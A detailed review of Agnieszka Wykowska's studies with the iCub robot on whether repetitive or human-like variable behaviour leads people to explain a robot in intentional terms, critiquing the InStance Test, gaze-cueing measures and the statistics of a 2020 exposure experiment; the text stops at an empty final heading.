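# Agnieszka Wykowska's studies of repetitive and variable robot behaviour and perceived intentionality

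## How the studies measure whether people see a robot as intentional

Agnieszka Wykowska is a cognitive neuroscientist who leads the research unit on social cognition in human-robot interaction at the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Genoa. Her group studies when people treat a humanoid robot as having intentions rather than as a machine running its program. Most of the experiments use iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. According to IIT's staff page *Agnieszka Wykowska*, she won a European Research Council grant for this work in 2016, for a project called InStance.

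### Two ways of explaining a robot

The project's name comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described several "stances" people can take when they explain and predict what something will do. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, illustrates them with a robotic vacuum cleaner. Its battery light comes on and it turns towards the kitchen, where the docking station is. An observer who takes the design stance explains the turn by how the machine works: the charge has dropped below some threshold, and the program sends the robot back to its dock. An observer who takes the intentional stance explains it by beliefs and desires. The robot wants to recharge and believes the dock is in the kitchen. Both observers will expect it to keep going towards the kitchen. (Dennett also had a physical stance, which means predicting from the laws of physics. These experiments leave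 it aside.)

People can describe a vacuum cleaner in mental terms without believing it has a mind. In a passage quoted in Datteri's *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (2025), Dennett wrote that his definition "does not say that intentional systems really have beliefs and desires", only that ascribing them helps to explain and predict. Thellman and Ziemke's *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (2019) gives the example of Donald Duck chasing two chipmunks who are stealing his popcorn. Viewers explain the chase by his anger, though they know he has no mental states. Thellman and Ziemke add that a person may describe a robot in mental terms and then, when asked outright, deny that it has a mind. So when an experiment finds that participants "adopted the intentional stance" towards iCub, the finding concerns how they described the robot, not whether they believed it had a mind. Datteri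 notes that few studies of human-robot interaction have set out to test that belief.

### The InStance Test

*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) introduced the InStance Test, the group's main questionnaire. Each of its 34 items shows a sequence of three photographs of iCub doing something ordinary with objects or people, above a slider with a sentence at each end. In one item, iCub is playing cards. Its human opponent looks away, iCub leans towards the opponent's cards, and then iCub sits back. One sentence explains the lean as an attempt to cheat, the other as a momentary loss of balance.

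The participant drags the slider from the middle towards the sentence that seems the more plausible description. The mental sentence is on the left in half the items and on the right in the rest, and the items appear in random order. The slider runs from 0 at the fully mechanical end to 100 at the fully mental end, and a participant's score is the average over all items.

Before the main data collection, the researchers asked 14 people with philosophy degrees to rate the sentences without the pictures, from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2, as intended. The mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale, and the researchers rewrote 15 of the 35 pairs they had at that point. They acknowledge that the wording still needs a closer look.

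In the 2019 study, 106 Italian speakers took the test online. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as people's answers to different items rise and fall together, was 0.83. That is good for a questionnaire, but it does not establish what the items measure. The average score was 40.73, somewhat on the mechanical side of the midpoint.

Marchesi and colleagues also report that this average differs significantly from 0, and conclude that people sometimes choose mental explanations. The conclusion is right, but the test is very easy to pass because the scale has no negative values, so the average is above 0 unless every answer is completely mechanical. The spread of scores is more informative. Item averages range from 10.07 to 78.16, with nine of the 34 above 50. Of the 89 respondents who had no familiarity with robots, 27 averaged above the midpoint and 62 below it.

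Item scores seem to depend quite a lot on whether a person appears with iCub in the photographs. Averaging the item scores that Marchesi and colleagues published in 2019 gives about 54 for the eleven scenarios with one person and about 35 for the 21 listed as having none. Their discussion passes over this gap. They found no difference between scenarios with and without people, but they based this on a principal-components analysis, which examines which items correlate with each other, not which items score higher.

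To measure whether an encounter with the robot changes people's minds, later experiments split the test in two. In *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting* (Abubshait and Wykowska, 2020), participants took one half before the robot task and the other half afterwards, and the change is the second score minus the first. The researchers had checked that the two halves correlate. Participants never see the same item twice, so they cannot simply repeat their earlier answers. However, the two scores come from different pictures, so if one half happened to contain more scenarios that invite mental explanations, scores would rise or fall regardless of what the robot did. Including a comparison group that meets a different robot behaviour is therefore much more informative than a before-and-after difference alone. Half a test is also less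 reliable than a whole one. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, the standard one for shortened questionnaires, an alpha of 0.83 for 34 items falls to roughly 0.71 for 17.

Some papers report the score on a scale from 0 to 100, and others, including Abubshait and Wykowska's, use 0 to 10. Scores on the 0–10 scale can be multiplied by ten to compare them with the rest. The 2019 average of 40.73 is therefore equivalent to 4.07 on the 0–10 scale, and a rise of 0.5 on that scale is equivalent to 5 points on the 0–100 scale.

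### The gaze-cueing task

The other main measure uses reaction times instead of people's opinions. When someone looks to one side, observers tend to shift their attention the same way and then respond faster to things that appear there. The gaze-cueing effect is the size of that advantage, calculated as the reaction time when the target appears away from where the face looked minus the reaction time when it appears where the face looked.

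An experiment on eye contact shows how the subtraction works. Kompatsiari, Ciardo and Wykowska (2022), in *To Follow or Not to Follow Your Gaze*, ran the experiment in Italy, and Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues (2024), in *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*, repeated it in Singapore with another iCub. The robot sat facing the participant, between two screens. On each trial it opened its eyes and, for two seconds, looked either into the participant's eyes or down at the desk. It then turned its head and eyes to one of the screens. One second after it began to turn, a T or a V appeared on one of the screens for 200 milliseconds, and the participant pressed a key to identify the letter. The robot looked at the screen where the letter would appear on half the trials, so following its gaze gave no advantage overall.

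After eye contact, the Italian participants took an average of 478.85 ms to respond when the letter appeared on the screen iCub was looking at and 493.01 ms when it appeared on the other screen, a difference of about 14 ms. Without eye contact, the averages were 480.61 ms and 485.65 ms, a difference of about 5 ms.

| Country | Robot's gaze before the cue | Letter on the other screen (ms) | Letter where iCub looked (ms) | Gaze-cueing effect (ms) |
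|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Eye contact | 493.01 | 478.85 | 14.16 |
| Italy | No eye contact | 485.65 | 480.61 | 5.04 |
| Singapore | Eye contact | 462.45 | 445.49 | 16.96 |
| Singapore | No eye contact | 454.70 | 444.09 | 10.61 |

The gaze-cueing effects are small, between 1 and 4 per cent of the reaction times used to calculate them. The joint analysis of 32 participants in Italy and 35 in Singapore found an effect both with and without eye contact, and it was larger with eye contact (p = .002 for the difference). When the robot avoided participants' eyes, the effect was about twice as large for Singaporeans as for Italians, but the analysis found no significant influence of nationality.

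Researchers treat a few extra milliseconds as a sign of social engagement mostly because the effect changes with what people believe about the gazer. In *I See What You Mean*, Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues (2012) showed participants the same pictures of a human face and a robot face throughout, but varied what participants were told about each. Wykowska, Chaminade and Cheng (2016) summarise the result in *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*. When participants believed that a person was controlling the robot's eyes, the robot's gaze shifted their attention as much as the human face did, and when they believed that the human face belonged to a mannequin, its effect shrank to the robot's level. Other experiments that Abubshait and Wykowska review found stronger effects when the gazer had higher social rank or seemed trustworthy.

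Part of the gaze-cueing effect does not depend on seeing the robot as intentional. People's attention follows a gaze even when it usually points the wrong way, which suggests a reflex. Arrows shift attention too, and *Can the robot "see" what I see?*, a study with the small humanoid robot NAO, concludes that a gaze-cueing effect alone does not make a robot a social agent. Kompatsiari and colleagues also ran a version in which the letter appeared where iCub looked on only a quarter of the trials, so participants had to resist its gaze. In that version, eye contact alone did not change the effect. The researchers conclude that gaze cueing is driven mainly by strategic control and that social factors only modulate it. A difference between two conditions with the same head movement and timing is therefore better evidence of a social process than the mere presence of an effect, which shows very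 little.

Even such a difference can be hard to interpret. In *Adopting the intentional stance interferes with social attention*, Marchesi, Kompatsiari and colleagues had participants share an experience with iCub meant to make it seem intentional before giving them the gaze task. This time the effect appeared whether or not the robot made eye contact. They suggest that people who already saw the robot as intentional may have taken the averted gaze as a signal too. They may well be right, in which case a smaller difference between eye contact and no eye contact could indicate more social engagement or less, depending on what else has happened.

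### Two objections

Thellman and Ziemke complain that research on robots and the intentional stance runs together four different questions:

- whether robots have minds
- whether people believe they do
- which mental states people ascribe to them
- whether ascribing mental states helps people predict what a robot will do

In their view, Dennett's idea is really about the last of these. Nobody needs to attribute beliefs and desires to a thermostat to predict what it will do, but Dennett thought there was practically no other way to predict a chess computer's moves. Where a humanoid robot falls between those two is an open question. They list the InStance Test among the studies that leave it open, because none of these studies checked how people's ideas about a robot affect their predictions of its behaviour.

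They also cite the 2012 gaze paper as an example of the confusion, and in that case the criticism has some merit. Telling participants that a person is moving a robot's eyes changes their belief about who is in control, but it doesn't necessarily change how they would explain a robot that runs on its own program, as in most of the group's later work. Datteri adds that such experiments manipulate the stance only indirectly, without making sure that the manipulation worked.

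Datteri's own objection is that the InStance Test captures whether people ascribe beliefs and desires to a robot, but not whether they ascribe rationality to it. Dennett's definition includes both. To take the intentional stance is to treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act sensibly on that basis. Datteri argues that people can ascribe beliefs and desires without ascribing rationality. A pedestrian might think that a self-driving car "wants" to avoid hurting anyone and still expect it to do something stupid at the crossing. An observer might think that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to recharge, but predict its behaviour from a fixed rule (when it wants to charge, it turns towards the dock) without considering whether the rule is reasonable. Both people would choose the test's mental sentences. Datteri also doubts that the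 mechanical sentences are purely mechanical. One of them describes iCub as "tracking" a girl's hand, and it is hard to track something without representing it.

The best reply is probably that the test was designed for a more modest purpose. In 2019 Marchesi and colleagues wanted to find out whether people sometimes prefer a mental explanation to a mechanical one, and to provide a baseline for later comparisons. They said that people may treat robots only *as if* they had mental states. If a change in iCub's behaviour shifts the score and a control behaviour doesn't, the difference is informative even if nobody can interpret a score of 41 on its own. Some items also seem to involve rationality indirectly. "Trying to cheat" explains why iCub leaned over only because leaning over is a sensible way to see someone's cards. Datteri also concedes that ascribed rationality may matter less for fast,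 reflexive reactions, which are at least part of what the gaze task measures.

The group's other defence is that the stance comes in degrees. The 2024 paper on the Singapore replications describes it as possibly "not a binary choice but rather a gradient", so that someone could lean towards mental explanations without accepting everything in Dennett's definition. The 2019 data fit this mostly in the sense that people can favour mental explanations more or less often. Individual slider positions bunched towards the two ends, and a typical item had a standard deviation of nearly 40 points. An average of 41 therefore looks more like the result of people explaining some scenarios mentally and others mechanically than of a consistently moderate view.

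No item has participants predict what iCub will do next, so none of this answers the point about prediction. Wykowska (2020), in *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*, grants that turning the stance into something measurable is "quite challenging", and that different methods may have produced the field's conflicting results. Among the critics, Thellman and Ziemke propose false-belief tasks, in which the robot sees an object in one place, someone moves the object while the robot is away, and the participant says where the robot will look. Datteri points to a 1995 experiment by Gergely and colleagues in which 12-month-old infants watched a ball curve around an obstacle to reach a goal. With the obstacle gone, the infants were more surprised when the ball took the same curved path than when it went straight, as if they had expected it to act sensibly.

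## Testing what repetition does: the 2020 gaze experiment

Gaze-cueing effects are small, so researchers have to average them over many trials. One face-to-face study that Abubshait and Wykowska cite used 160. When a robot provides the gaze, it opens its eyes, looks at the participant and turns left or right in nearly the same way on every trial. Abubshait and Wykowska suspected that this repetition makes a robot seem mechanical. If so, a long gaze task would weaken the impression of intentionality that researchers want to study.

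In the 2020 experiment, groups of people completed different numbers of gaze trials with iCub, taking half of the InStance Test before the trials and half after. The researchers expected the number of trials to affect both the change in score and the relationship between a person's score and how strongly that person followed iCub's gaze.

### Design and sample

Participants sat about 125 cm from iCub and did much the same letter task as in the eye-contact experiment by Kompatsiari and colleagues. The robot's gaze again did not predict where the letter would appear. This time the letter appeared half a second after the turn instead of a full second. iCub also made eye contact on every trial, so this experiment did not compare eye contact with its absence.

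After 16 practice trials, the short-exposure group completed 96 trials, the medium group 176 and the long group 256. Participants rated iCub's engagement after every block of 16 trials. Based on the published timings, 96 trials take eight or nine minutes and 256 take more than twenty.

The researchers planned to test 63 people, 21 in each group. COVID-19 lockdowns ended recruitment at 27, and the researchers excluded one person whose gaze-cueing effect was more than three standard deviations below the mean. That left 26 people, or about nine per group.

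Even the figure of 63 people was optimistic, because it was based on an effect size of 0.4, which the paper calls medium. On Cohen's f, the usual scale for comparing three groups, 0.4 is large and 0.25 is medium. Detecting a medium effect would have required about 159 people. With 27, the chance of detecting even the large effect is only about 40 per cent.

### What the groups did

| Exposure | Trials | InStance score before (0–10) | InStance score after | Change (SD) | Gaze-cueing effect in ms (SD) |
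|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 96 | 4.20 | 4.77 | +0.57 (1.27) | 7.65 (11.80) |
| Medium | 176 | 3.18 | 3.76 | +0.58 (1.12) | 12.62 (13.86) |
| Long | 256 | 3.98 | 4.06 | +0.08 (1.18) | 15.26 (10.19) |

Scores rose by almost exactly the same amount in the short and medium groups and hardly changed in the long group. These results don't show that repetition made iCub seem more mechanical than it had at the start. At most, they link the longest exposure to a lack of increase in scores.

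The rise in scores may not be due to the gaze task, because the two halves of the InStance Test use different pictures and no group took both halves without the task. This problem does not affect differences between the exposure groups.

Those differences are small for groups of this size, though. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so with nine people per group, the 0.49-point gap between short and long exposure has a standard error of about 0.58, and chance would often produce a gap that big. The gaze-cueing effect doubled from short to long exposure, which is somewhat better evidence but still weak, because the 7.6 ms difference has a standard error of about 5 ms.

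(The paper also gives a standard deviation of 0.08 for the long group's second InStance score. This must be a misprint. If scores had varied by 1.66 before the task and by 0.08 after it, the changes would have varied by at least 1.58, and the paper puts that figure at 1.18.)

### Where the "linear" decline comes from

Abubshait and Wykowska used Bayesian models instead of significance tests because they were short of participants. A Bayesian model starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the values that seem plausible before the data are seen. Updating the prior with the data gives a second distribution, the posterior. A 90 per cent credible interval contains 90 per cent of the posterior probability, so if the model and the prior are reasonable, there is a 90 per cent chance that the true value lies inside it. When the interval for an effect includes zero, the data are compatible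 with an effect in either direction or with practically no effect.

The questionnaire model predicts each person's change in score from exposure length and first score. Its estimates are 1.87 points for short exposure (90 per cent interval 1.01 to 2.72), 1.57 for medium (0.77 to 2.39) and 1.32 for long (0.53 to 2.12). Based on these estimates, the paper describes a linear relationship between exposure length and adopting the intentional stance.

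These estimates look odd, since no group's average actually rose by more than 0.58. They make sense as predictions for a person whose first score was 0. Suppose the model takes off 0.31 points of change for every point of first score. Then:

- short: 1.87 − 0.31 × 4.20 = 0.57
- medium: 1.57 − 0.31 × 3.18 = 0.58
- long: 1.32 − 0.31 × 3.98 = 0.09

The paper doesn't report the 0.31, but that value reproduces all three raw changes to within 0.01.

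The drop from short to medium exposure comes entirely from the adjustment for first scores. The medium group started about a point lower than the short group, and people who start low tend to rise more, partly because chance contributes to an unusually low first score. The model therefore predicts that the medium group will rise by about 0.3 points more than the short group. The two groups rose by the same amount, so the medium group's adjusted score is about 0.3 points lower. Adjusting for first scores is normal and sensible, but this adjustment relies on a slope estimated from 26 people. Without it, the change in score is the same in the short and medium groups and lower in the long group, which is poor evidence for a straight-line decline.

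### Overlap is not the probability of a difference

Abubshait and Wykowska give two incompatible estimates of how likely it is that the groups really differ. They first report a 27 per cent chance that the short and medium means "overlap", and a 12 per cent chance for short and long, and take these low figures as signs of a meaningful difference. They then calculate that the 90 per cent intervals overlap by 83 per cent for short and medium and by 70 per cent for short and long. Subtracting these figures from 100, they conclude that the chance of a true difference is 17 and 30 per cent respectively. A reader could therefore put the chance of a true difference between short and long exposure at either 88 or 30 per cent.

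The subtraction is a mistake because two intervals can overlap a great deal even when one mean is very probably higher than the other. The right method is to calculate the posterior distribution of the difference between the groups and see how much of it lies above zero. The 27 and 12 per cent figures are about what this method would give for the chance that the true order is the reverse of the estimated one. If that is what they are, there is an 88 per cent chance that short exposure raises scores more than long exposure does, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

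The discussion section makes things worse by reporting that the probability of a positive change "decreased by 73%" from short to medium exposure, and by 88 per cent from short to long. Those percentages express confidence that there was a decrease, not how large it was.

The paper analyses the gaze-cueing results in the same way. It uses the overlap of the intervals to derive a 38 per cent chance of a difference between short and medium exposure and a 60 per cent chance of one between short and long, but neither figure can be accepted as stated.

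### Initial scores and gaze following

According to the abstract, gaze following was also positively related to how much intention people attributed to the robot, and this relationship "became more negative" with longer exposure. These attribution scores come from before the gaze task, so the finding is about whether people who already favoured mental explanations followed iCub's gaze more.

| Term in the model | Estimate (ms per InStance point) | 90% credible interval |
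|---|---|---|
| Slope with short exposure | 1.27 | −1.45 to 3.95 |
| Difference in slope, medium minus short | −1.92 | −6.34 to 2.57 |
| Difference in slope, long minus short | −2.99 | −8.29 to 2.33 |

With short exposure, a person who scored one point higher on the 0–10 scale would have a gaze-cueing effect 1.27 ms larger. With medium exposure, the difference is 1.27 − 1.92 = −0.65 ms per point, and with long exposure it is 1.27 − 2.99 = −1.72 ms. Taken literally, these estimates mean that people who initially saw iCub as more intentional followed its gaze slightly more than others in a short session and slightly less in a long one.

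However, all three intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with a slope that reverses, but also with no relationship between the two measures at any exposure length. Abubshait and Wykowska write that the evidence here "is not very strong" and that the sample may be the reason. Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent*, cite the experiment as having shown the positive relationship, without mentioning the reversal or the uncertainty.

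### Does the Bayesian analysis make up for the small sample?

Abubshait and Wykowska defend their approach by arguing that good priors can improve estimates from small samples, and that roboticists learn more from probabilities than from whether a result is significant. They add that studies of human-robot interaction often have only about 20 participants because the protocols are so demanding. They also believe that their own results are stable, especially since they used uninformative priors, which widen the intervals and so make the conclusions conservative.

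The argument about probabilities is good if the probabilities are calculated correctly. The arguments about priors conflict. A prior helps with a small sample when it adds information from elsewhere. The researchers mention that they could have taken one from earlier gaze-cueing experiments with iCub, but they chose an uninformative prior, which adds almost no information. Their estimates therefore depend on the same 26 people as those from an ordinary regression would, and are about as uncertain.

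It's also doubtful that the priors were uninformative throughout. The methods section describes them as centred on the observed mean, with a standard deviation of 10. That is wide enough to make hardly any difference on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 10, but it isn't very wide for gaze-cueing effects. The posterior for the medium group's effect has a standard deviation of about 6 ms, so a prior with a standard deviation of 10 ms could have contributed a fair amount of the apparent certainty. Because the prior was centred on the observed mean, it would have done so by counting the same data twice.

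The defence therefore justifies reporting uncertain estimates from a small sample instead of discarding them, but it does not make them less uncertain.

### Why repetition might matter

Abubshait and Wykowska explain the result with a theory of anthropomorphism that Nicholas Epley and colleagues published in 2007. According to the theory, people ascribe human-like minds to things partly because they want to understand and predict those things, a motive called effectance motivation. After a robot has looked left or right a hundred times, people have little left to work out about its behaviour, so the motive weakens and they have less reason to think about what the robot believes or wants.

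They support this with brain-imaging work in which repeated actions reduced activity in regions involved in understanding others' actions when a robot performed them, but not when a human did. They also cite studies in which children were very engaged with a social robot at first but later lost interest. Both findings fit the theory, but none of these studies measured whether people switched from mental to mechanical explanations.

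The 2020 experiment does not test the theory directly either. Before and after the gaze task, participants rated how well they could predict iCub's actions. These ratings could have shown whether predictability rose with exposure and whether scores fell as it rose. The researchers treated the ratings as exploratory, reported them in the supplement and did not use them when discussing effectance motivation.

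Longer exposure also changed more than the amount of repetition. Compared with the short group, the long group spent more than twice as much time with the robot, had more practice at the letter task, rated iCub's engagement 16 times instead of six, and probably got more tired and bored. Any of these differences could affect later questionnaire answers. Isolating the effect of repetition would have required another group that spent just as long with iCub while the robot behaved less uniformly. Later experiments from Wykowska's team vary the robot's timing or movement, but use other tasks.

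### The proposed trade-off

The paper's practical conclusion is that researchers need many trials to measure gaze cueing well, but the same trials may spoil the measurement of the intentional stance.

The gaze-cueing half of this argument is flawed because more trials make an average more precise, not larger. Better measurement alone therefore cannot explain why the effect grew from 7.65 to 15.26 ms. Either the growth was due to chance, or people followed iCub's gaze more as the session went on. Comparing the first 96 trials of all three groups would help distinguish these possibilities, since everyone had done the same task up to that point, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

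For the questionnaire, "spoil" is also a bit strong. If a monotonous robot comes to seem more mechanical, a lower InStance score measures that correctly. The lower score is a problem for researchers who use a long gaze task to study the effect of something else, such as eye contact. For them, the warning is worth heeding even on weak evidence, because precautions such as giving the questionnaire before a long block of trials are easy to take.

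### Repeated looks at the same object

Some 2025 experiments by a different group of researchers seem to point the other way, because repetition makes an agent look *more* purposeful. They use animated characters on a screen. The character sits behind a table, next to three blocks, and needs one of them to finish a model that the participant can't see. Sometimes it can get the block itself, and sometimes it needs help. On each trial it shifts its gaze three times, and the participant then decides whether to give it a block or nothing. Giving a block indicates that the participant took the looks as a request.

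Caruana, Hechler and colleagues (2025), in *The temporal context of eye contact influences perceptions of communicative intent*, analysed data from 137 people. When a character looked at a block, made eye contact and looked back at the same block, participants gave it a block on about 96 per cent of trials. When the second look went to a different block, they gave it one on 62 to 64 per cent. Participants responded in practically the same way to a robot character modelled on iCub as to a human-looking one. But every sequence with a repeated look at a block included eye contact between the two looks, so the experiment couldn't show whether repetition has the same effect without eye contact.

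*Autistic and Nonautistic People Evaluate Eye Contact Cues in Context*, by Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues (2025), separated eye contact from repetition, with 244 people in the analysis. The middle look was either eye contact or a glance at another block, and the last look either returned to the first block or did not. The experiment on human agency beliefs then repeated this design with 125 people and a human-looking character. Participants were told in one half that the character's gaze came from recordings of a person and in the other half that an AI system generated it, but this made little difference.

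| Eye contact | First and last look | Block given, robot character, original study (%) | Block given, human-looking character, replication (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Same block | 97 | 98 |
| Yes | Different blocks | 67 | 77 |
| No | Same block | 55 | 61 |
| No | Different blocks | 31 | 40 |

(The figures for the original study are simple averages over autistic and non-autistic participants and over longer and shorter middle looks.)

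Repetition raised the rate of giving by 20 points or more in every comparison, with or without eye contact. Even so, Hechler and colleagues do not think repeated looks are communicative on their own. They suggest that eye contact signals a wish to communicate, while looking back at a block signals that the block matters. Reaction times fit this fairly well. When the character looked twice at a block without making eye contact, participants were no faster to give than to withhold. The researchers take this as a sign that participants found the sequence ambiguous.

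Part of the result may also have a simpler explanation, because a character that looks back at the same block looks at one fewer block overall. Without eye contact, the sequence with no repetition includes all three blocks, which looks a lot like someone searching.

None of this contradicts the 2020 experiment, because "repetition" means something else there. The character on the screen looks back at one block within a few seconds, when it could have looked at another, so the participant can infer from the second look which block it might want. When iCub turned to the left for the fiftieth time, it had no object to ask for, and its gaze didn't predict where the letter would appear. The measures also differ, since participants in the block task judged whether a character was making a request rather than choosing between a mental and a mechanical explanation of its behaviour.

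A robot could easily show both kinds of repetition at once. Participants in the two Hechler experiments watched 192 of these short sequences, 96 in each half. The iCub short-exposure group saw 96 in total. The published analyses average over all 192 trials, so they don't show whether a second look at a block seems as much like a request at the end of a session as at the start.

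## Testing what human-like variability does

If a robot seems mechanical because it does the same thing every time, a robot that varies its behaviour should seem more intentional. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* suggested in 2016 that human-like behaviour might make people more likely to take the intentional stance towards robots. Variability is part of such behaviour, since people can't repeat an action with exactly the same movement and timing. Wykowska's group has tested variable robots several times, but much of this work measures whether the robot seems human or human-controlled, not whether people explain its behaviour by beliefs and intentions.

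### How to make a robot variable

The simplest way to vary a robot's timing is to draw each delay at random from the range that people show. Ghiglino, Willemse and colleagues (2020), in *At first sight*, varied the speed of iCub's eye movements this way. They estimated the duration of a human eye movement with a published formula, 37 ms plus 2.7 ms for each degree of turn, which gives about 200 ms for the 60-degree movements in the study. In the fixed version, iCub's eyes always took 200 ms. In the human-range version, the program picked any value from 100 to 300 ms with equal probability.

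Researchers can also replay a recording of a person. This preserves the person's mixture of fast and slow responses and their order, but the person was responding to what happened at the time, and the robot's new partner may act differently. With live human control, the robot moves when a hidden person presses a key. The timing can then respond to the participant, but the researchers can no longer give every participant the same behaviour.

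A program can match the range of human reaction times without matching the shape of their distribution. In this invented example, a person and a program each press a button ten times:

| Who presses | Reaction times in ms, fastest to slowest (invented) |
|---|---|
| Person | 310, 320, 330, 335, 340, 350, 365, 390, 450, 600 |
| Program | 310, 340, 375, 405, 440, 470, 505, 535, 570, 600 |

Both sets range from 310 to 600 ms, with similar standard deviations of about 88 and 98 ms. But eight of the person's ten presses took less than 400 ms, while only three of the program's did, because its presses are spread evenly across the range. A program produces this even spread when it chooses every value in a human range with equal probability.

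*Embodied artificial agents* describes healthy movement as between rigid and noisy, with structured variability. Adding more variability therefore doesn't automatically make movement more human-like.

### Guessing who controls the robot

In two experiments that Wykowska and colleagues published in 2015, participants sat opposite a humanoid robot that pointed or looked at something on a screen. In one condition, the robot always started to move after the same delay. In the other, a person's key presses set the delay. For pointing, an experimenter in another room pressed a key on each trial, and for gaze, the researchers used key-press times recorded earlier. Participants judged whether a person or a program was in control, without being told what to look for. They did better than chance, although they were not aware of which cues they used.

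Participants in the gaze experiment also completed a questionnaire on autistic traits, and those with fewer such traits were better at telling the two conditions apart. The participants were healthy adults, so the result applies to ordinary variation in these traits, not to differences between autistic and non-autistic people.

Participants could do well at this task without knowing what human timing is like. One robot's timing varied and the other's didn't, so a participant who sensed that one was unnaturally regular could call it the program and call the other one human. A harder test would give the program some variability too.

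Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022), in *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, ran such a test using a joint Simon task. In the ordinary Simon task, one person presses, for example, a left button for red shapes and a right button for green ones. Each shape appears at random on the left or right of the screen. Its position is irrelevant to the task, but people respond faster and more accurately when it appears on the same side as the correct button. In the joint version, two partners have one button each. *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* explains that the effect still occurs, even though each person has only one possible response. One explanation is that people keep track of their partner's action as well as their own. With a robot partner, the effect may depend on how people think of the robot. *Predictive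 Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine* describes an experiment that found the effect when the researchers introduced a humanoid robot as an active, intelligent agent, but not when they introduced it as a passive machine.

Ciardo and colleagues tested people in pairs. The two members sat in separate rooms, each with a robot as partner. Sometimes the other member of the pair controlled the robot's button presses, and sometimes a program did. According to IIT's *Human-like features in robot behaviour*, the researchers had measured an average human profile of response times and accuracy, and the program varied it slightly. Its reaction times stayed within the human range but were not distributed as a person's would be. After 100 trials, participants guessed whether a person or a program had been controlling the robot.

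Participants recognised when a human was controlling the robot more often than chance. When the program was controlling it, they could not tell that it was a program. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that the program passed their nonverbal Turing test.

News reports disagree about how often participants were right when the program controlled the robot. The journalist Sarah Wells, in *A new robotic twist on the “Turing test” fools human subjects*, reports that they were right 50 per cent of the time. Popular Science's *How an AI managed to confuse humans in an imitation game* reports that they were wrong more than 50 per cent of the time. The program passes either way, but the difference affects how to interpret the result for human control. If people simply prefer the answer "a person" and give it 55 per cent of the time, whoever is in control, they will be right 55 per cent of the time about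 human control and wrong 55 per cent of the time about the program, without being able to tell the two apart. That would fit Popular Science's version. If Wells is right, participants answered "a person" more often when it was true, so they were picking up something from the robot's behaviour. In that case, Wykowska's comment to Wells that participants "were not able to distinguish" a human from a program is too strong.

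Ciardo and colleagues cautiously suggest that people may use the range of variability as a hint of humanness. The experiment can't establish this, because IIT describes only two kinds of robot response, a person's and the varied program's. A program with fixed timing might also have passed as human. The 2015 experiments make that less likely, since people detected fixed delays in them, but those experiments used different tasks. It is also unclear how participants recognised human control. They may have noticed the shape of the timing distribution, but a live partner may also make different mistakes or adjust to the other player's pace.

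### Rating how human-like a robot looks

In *At first sight*, variability within the human range made almost no difference to how human-like iCub looked. The 34 participants watched videos of the robot's eyes moving back and forth between two positions and rated each video from 0 (not at all human-like) to 5 (extremely human-like). The researchers varied how long each movement took and how long the eyes paused between movements, using three settings for each.

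| Setting | Movement time (ms) | Mean rating | Pause (ms) | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 200 | 2.08 | 300 | 2.02 |
| Human-range variable | 100–300 | 2.12 | 200–400 | 2.08 |
| Slow variable | 300–500 | 2.25 | 400–600 | 2.35 |

The fixed and human-range settings did not differ significantly for either movements or pauses. The slow settings scored significantly higher than both. The abstract attributes the higher ratings to "slow but variable" movements, but no setting was both slow and fixed, so the variability may have had no effect.

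Eye-tracking showed that participants' eyes rested on the robot's eye region for an average of 460 ms at a time when its movement times were in the human range, compared with 428 ms when they were slow and 439 ms when they were fixed, though only the difference between human-range and slow was significant. After iCub turned its head, participants' first sideways glance in the same direction also landed further from the centre of its face if the robot's earlier pauses had varied within the human range (4.2 degrees) than if they had been fixed (2.6 degrees). Variable timing may therefore affect where people look without affecting how human they say the robot is.

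### Why "a person may be in control" doesn't mean "the robot has intentions"

When a participant guesses that a person is pressing iCub's button, the intentions belong to the person in the other room. The participant could be sure that a human was in control and still explain the robot itself in entirely mechanical terms, like a remote-controlled car. Someone could also be sure that a program was in control and still explain the robot's behaviour by its beliefs and desires, as Dennett's example of the chess computer shows. Whether a robot passes the nonverbal Turing test therefore does not establish whether people explain its behaviour by its own beliefs and desires.

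*Can I get your (robot) attention* (Ghiglino, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2020) included both kinds of judgement. Its 79 participants watched iCub "play" solitaire on a laptop while film clips on another screen served as a distraction. They saw two eight-minute sequences of eye and head movements, in counterbalanced order. One replayed the movements of a person who had played the same game with the same clips. The other used a single pattern based on the averages of that recording, in which iCub's eyes moved repeatedly from left to right and every distraction produced the same head turn. After each sequence, participants took the InStance Test and rated the robot on the Godspeed questionnaire, which covers how human-like, animated and likeable it seems.

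The researchers asked the first 40 people just to watch carefully. Afterwards, 14 correctly identified the human behaviour, 9 chose the wrong one and 17 did not identify either as human. If the 23 who chose had been guessing, they would have done at least this well about one time in five. The other 39 people knew from the start that one behaviour came from a human recording and that they had to find it, and 31 did. People can evidently see the difference, but most do not seem to notice it, or interpret it correctly, unless they are looking for it.

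InStance scores showed no significant effect of the robot's behaviour (p = .146), of the instructions, or of the two in combination. The group that knew what to look for rated the replayed human behaviour higher for human-likeness and animacy. These ratings followed what participants believed, even when they were wrong. The eight who mistook the repetitive behaviour for the human one rated it as more human-like than the others did. An analysis of whether InStance scores also followed these beliefs gave a borderline result (p = .045), but none of the follow-up comparisons was significant. Most of this group recognised the human movement, which changed how human the robot seemed to them but did not reliably change how they explained iCub's behaviour.

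### Rare hesitation

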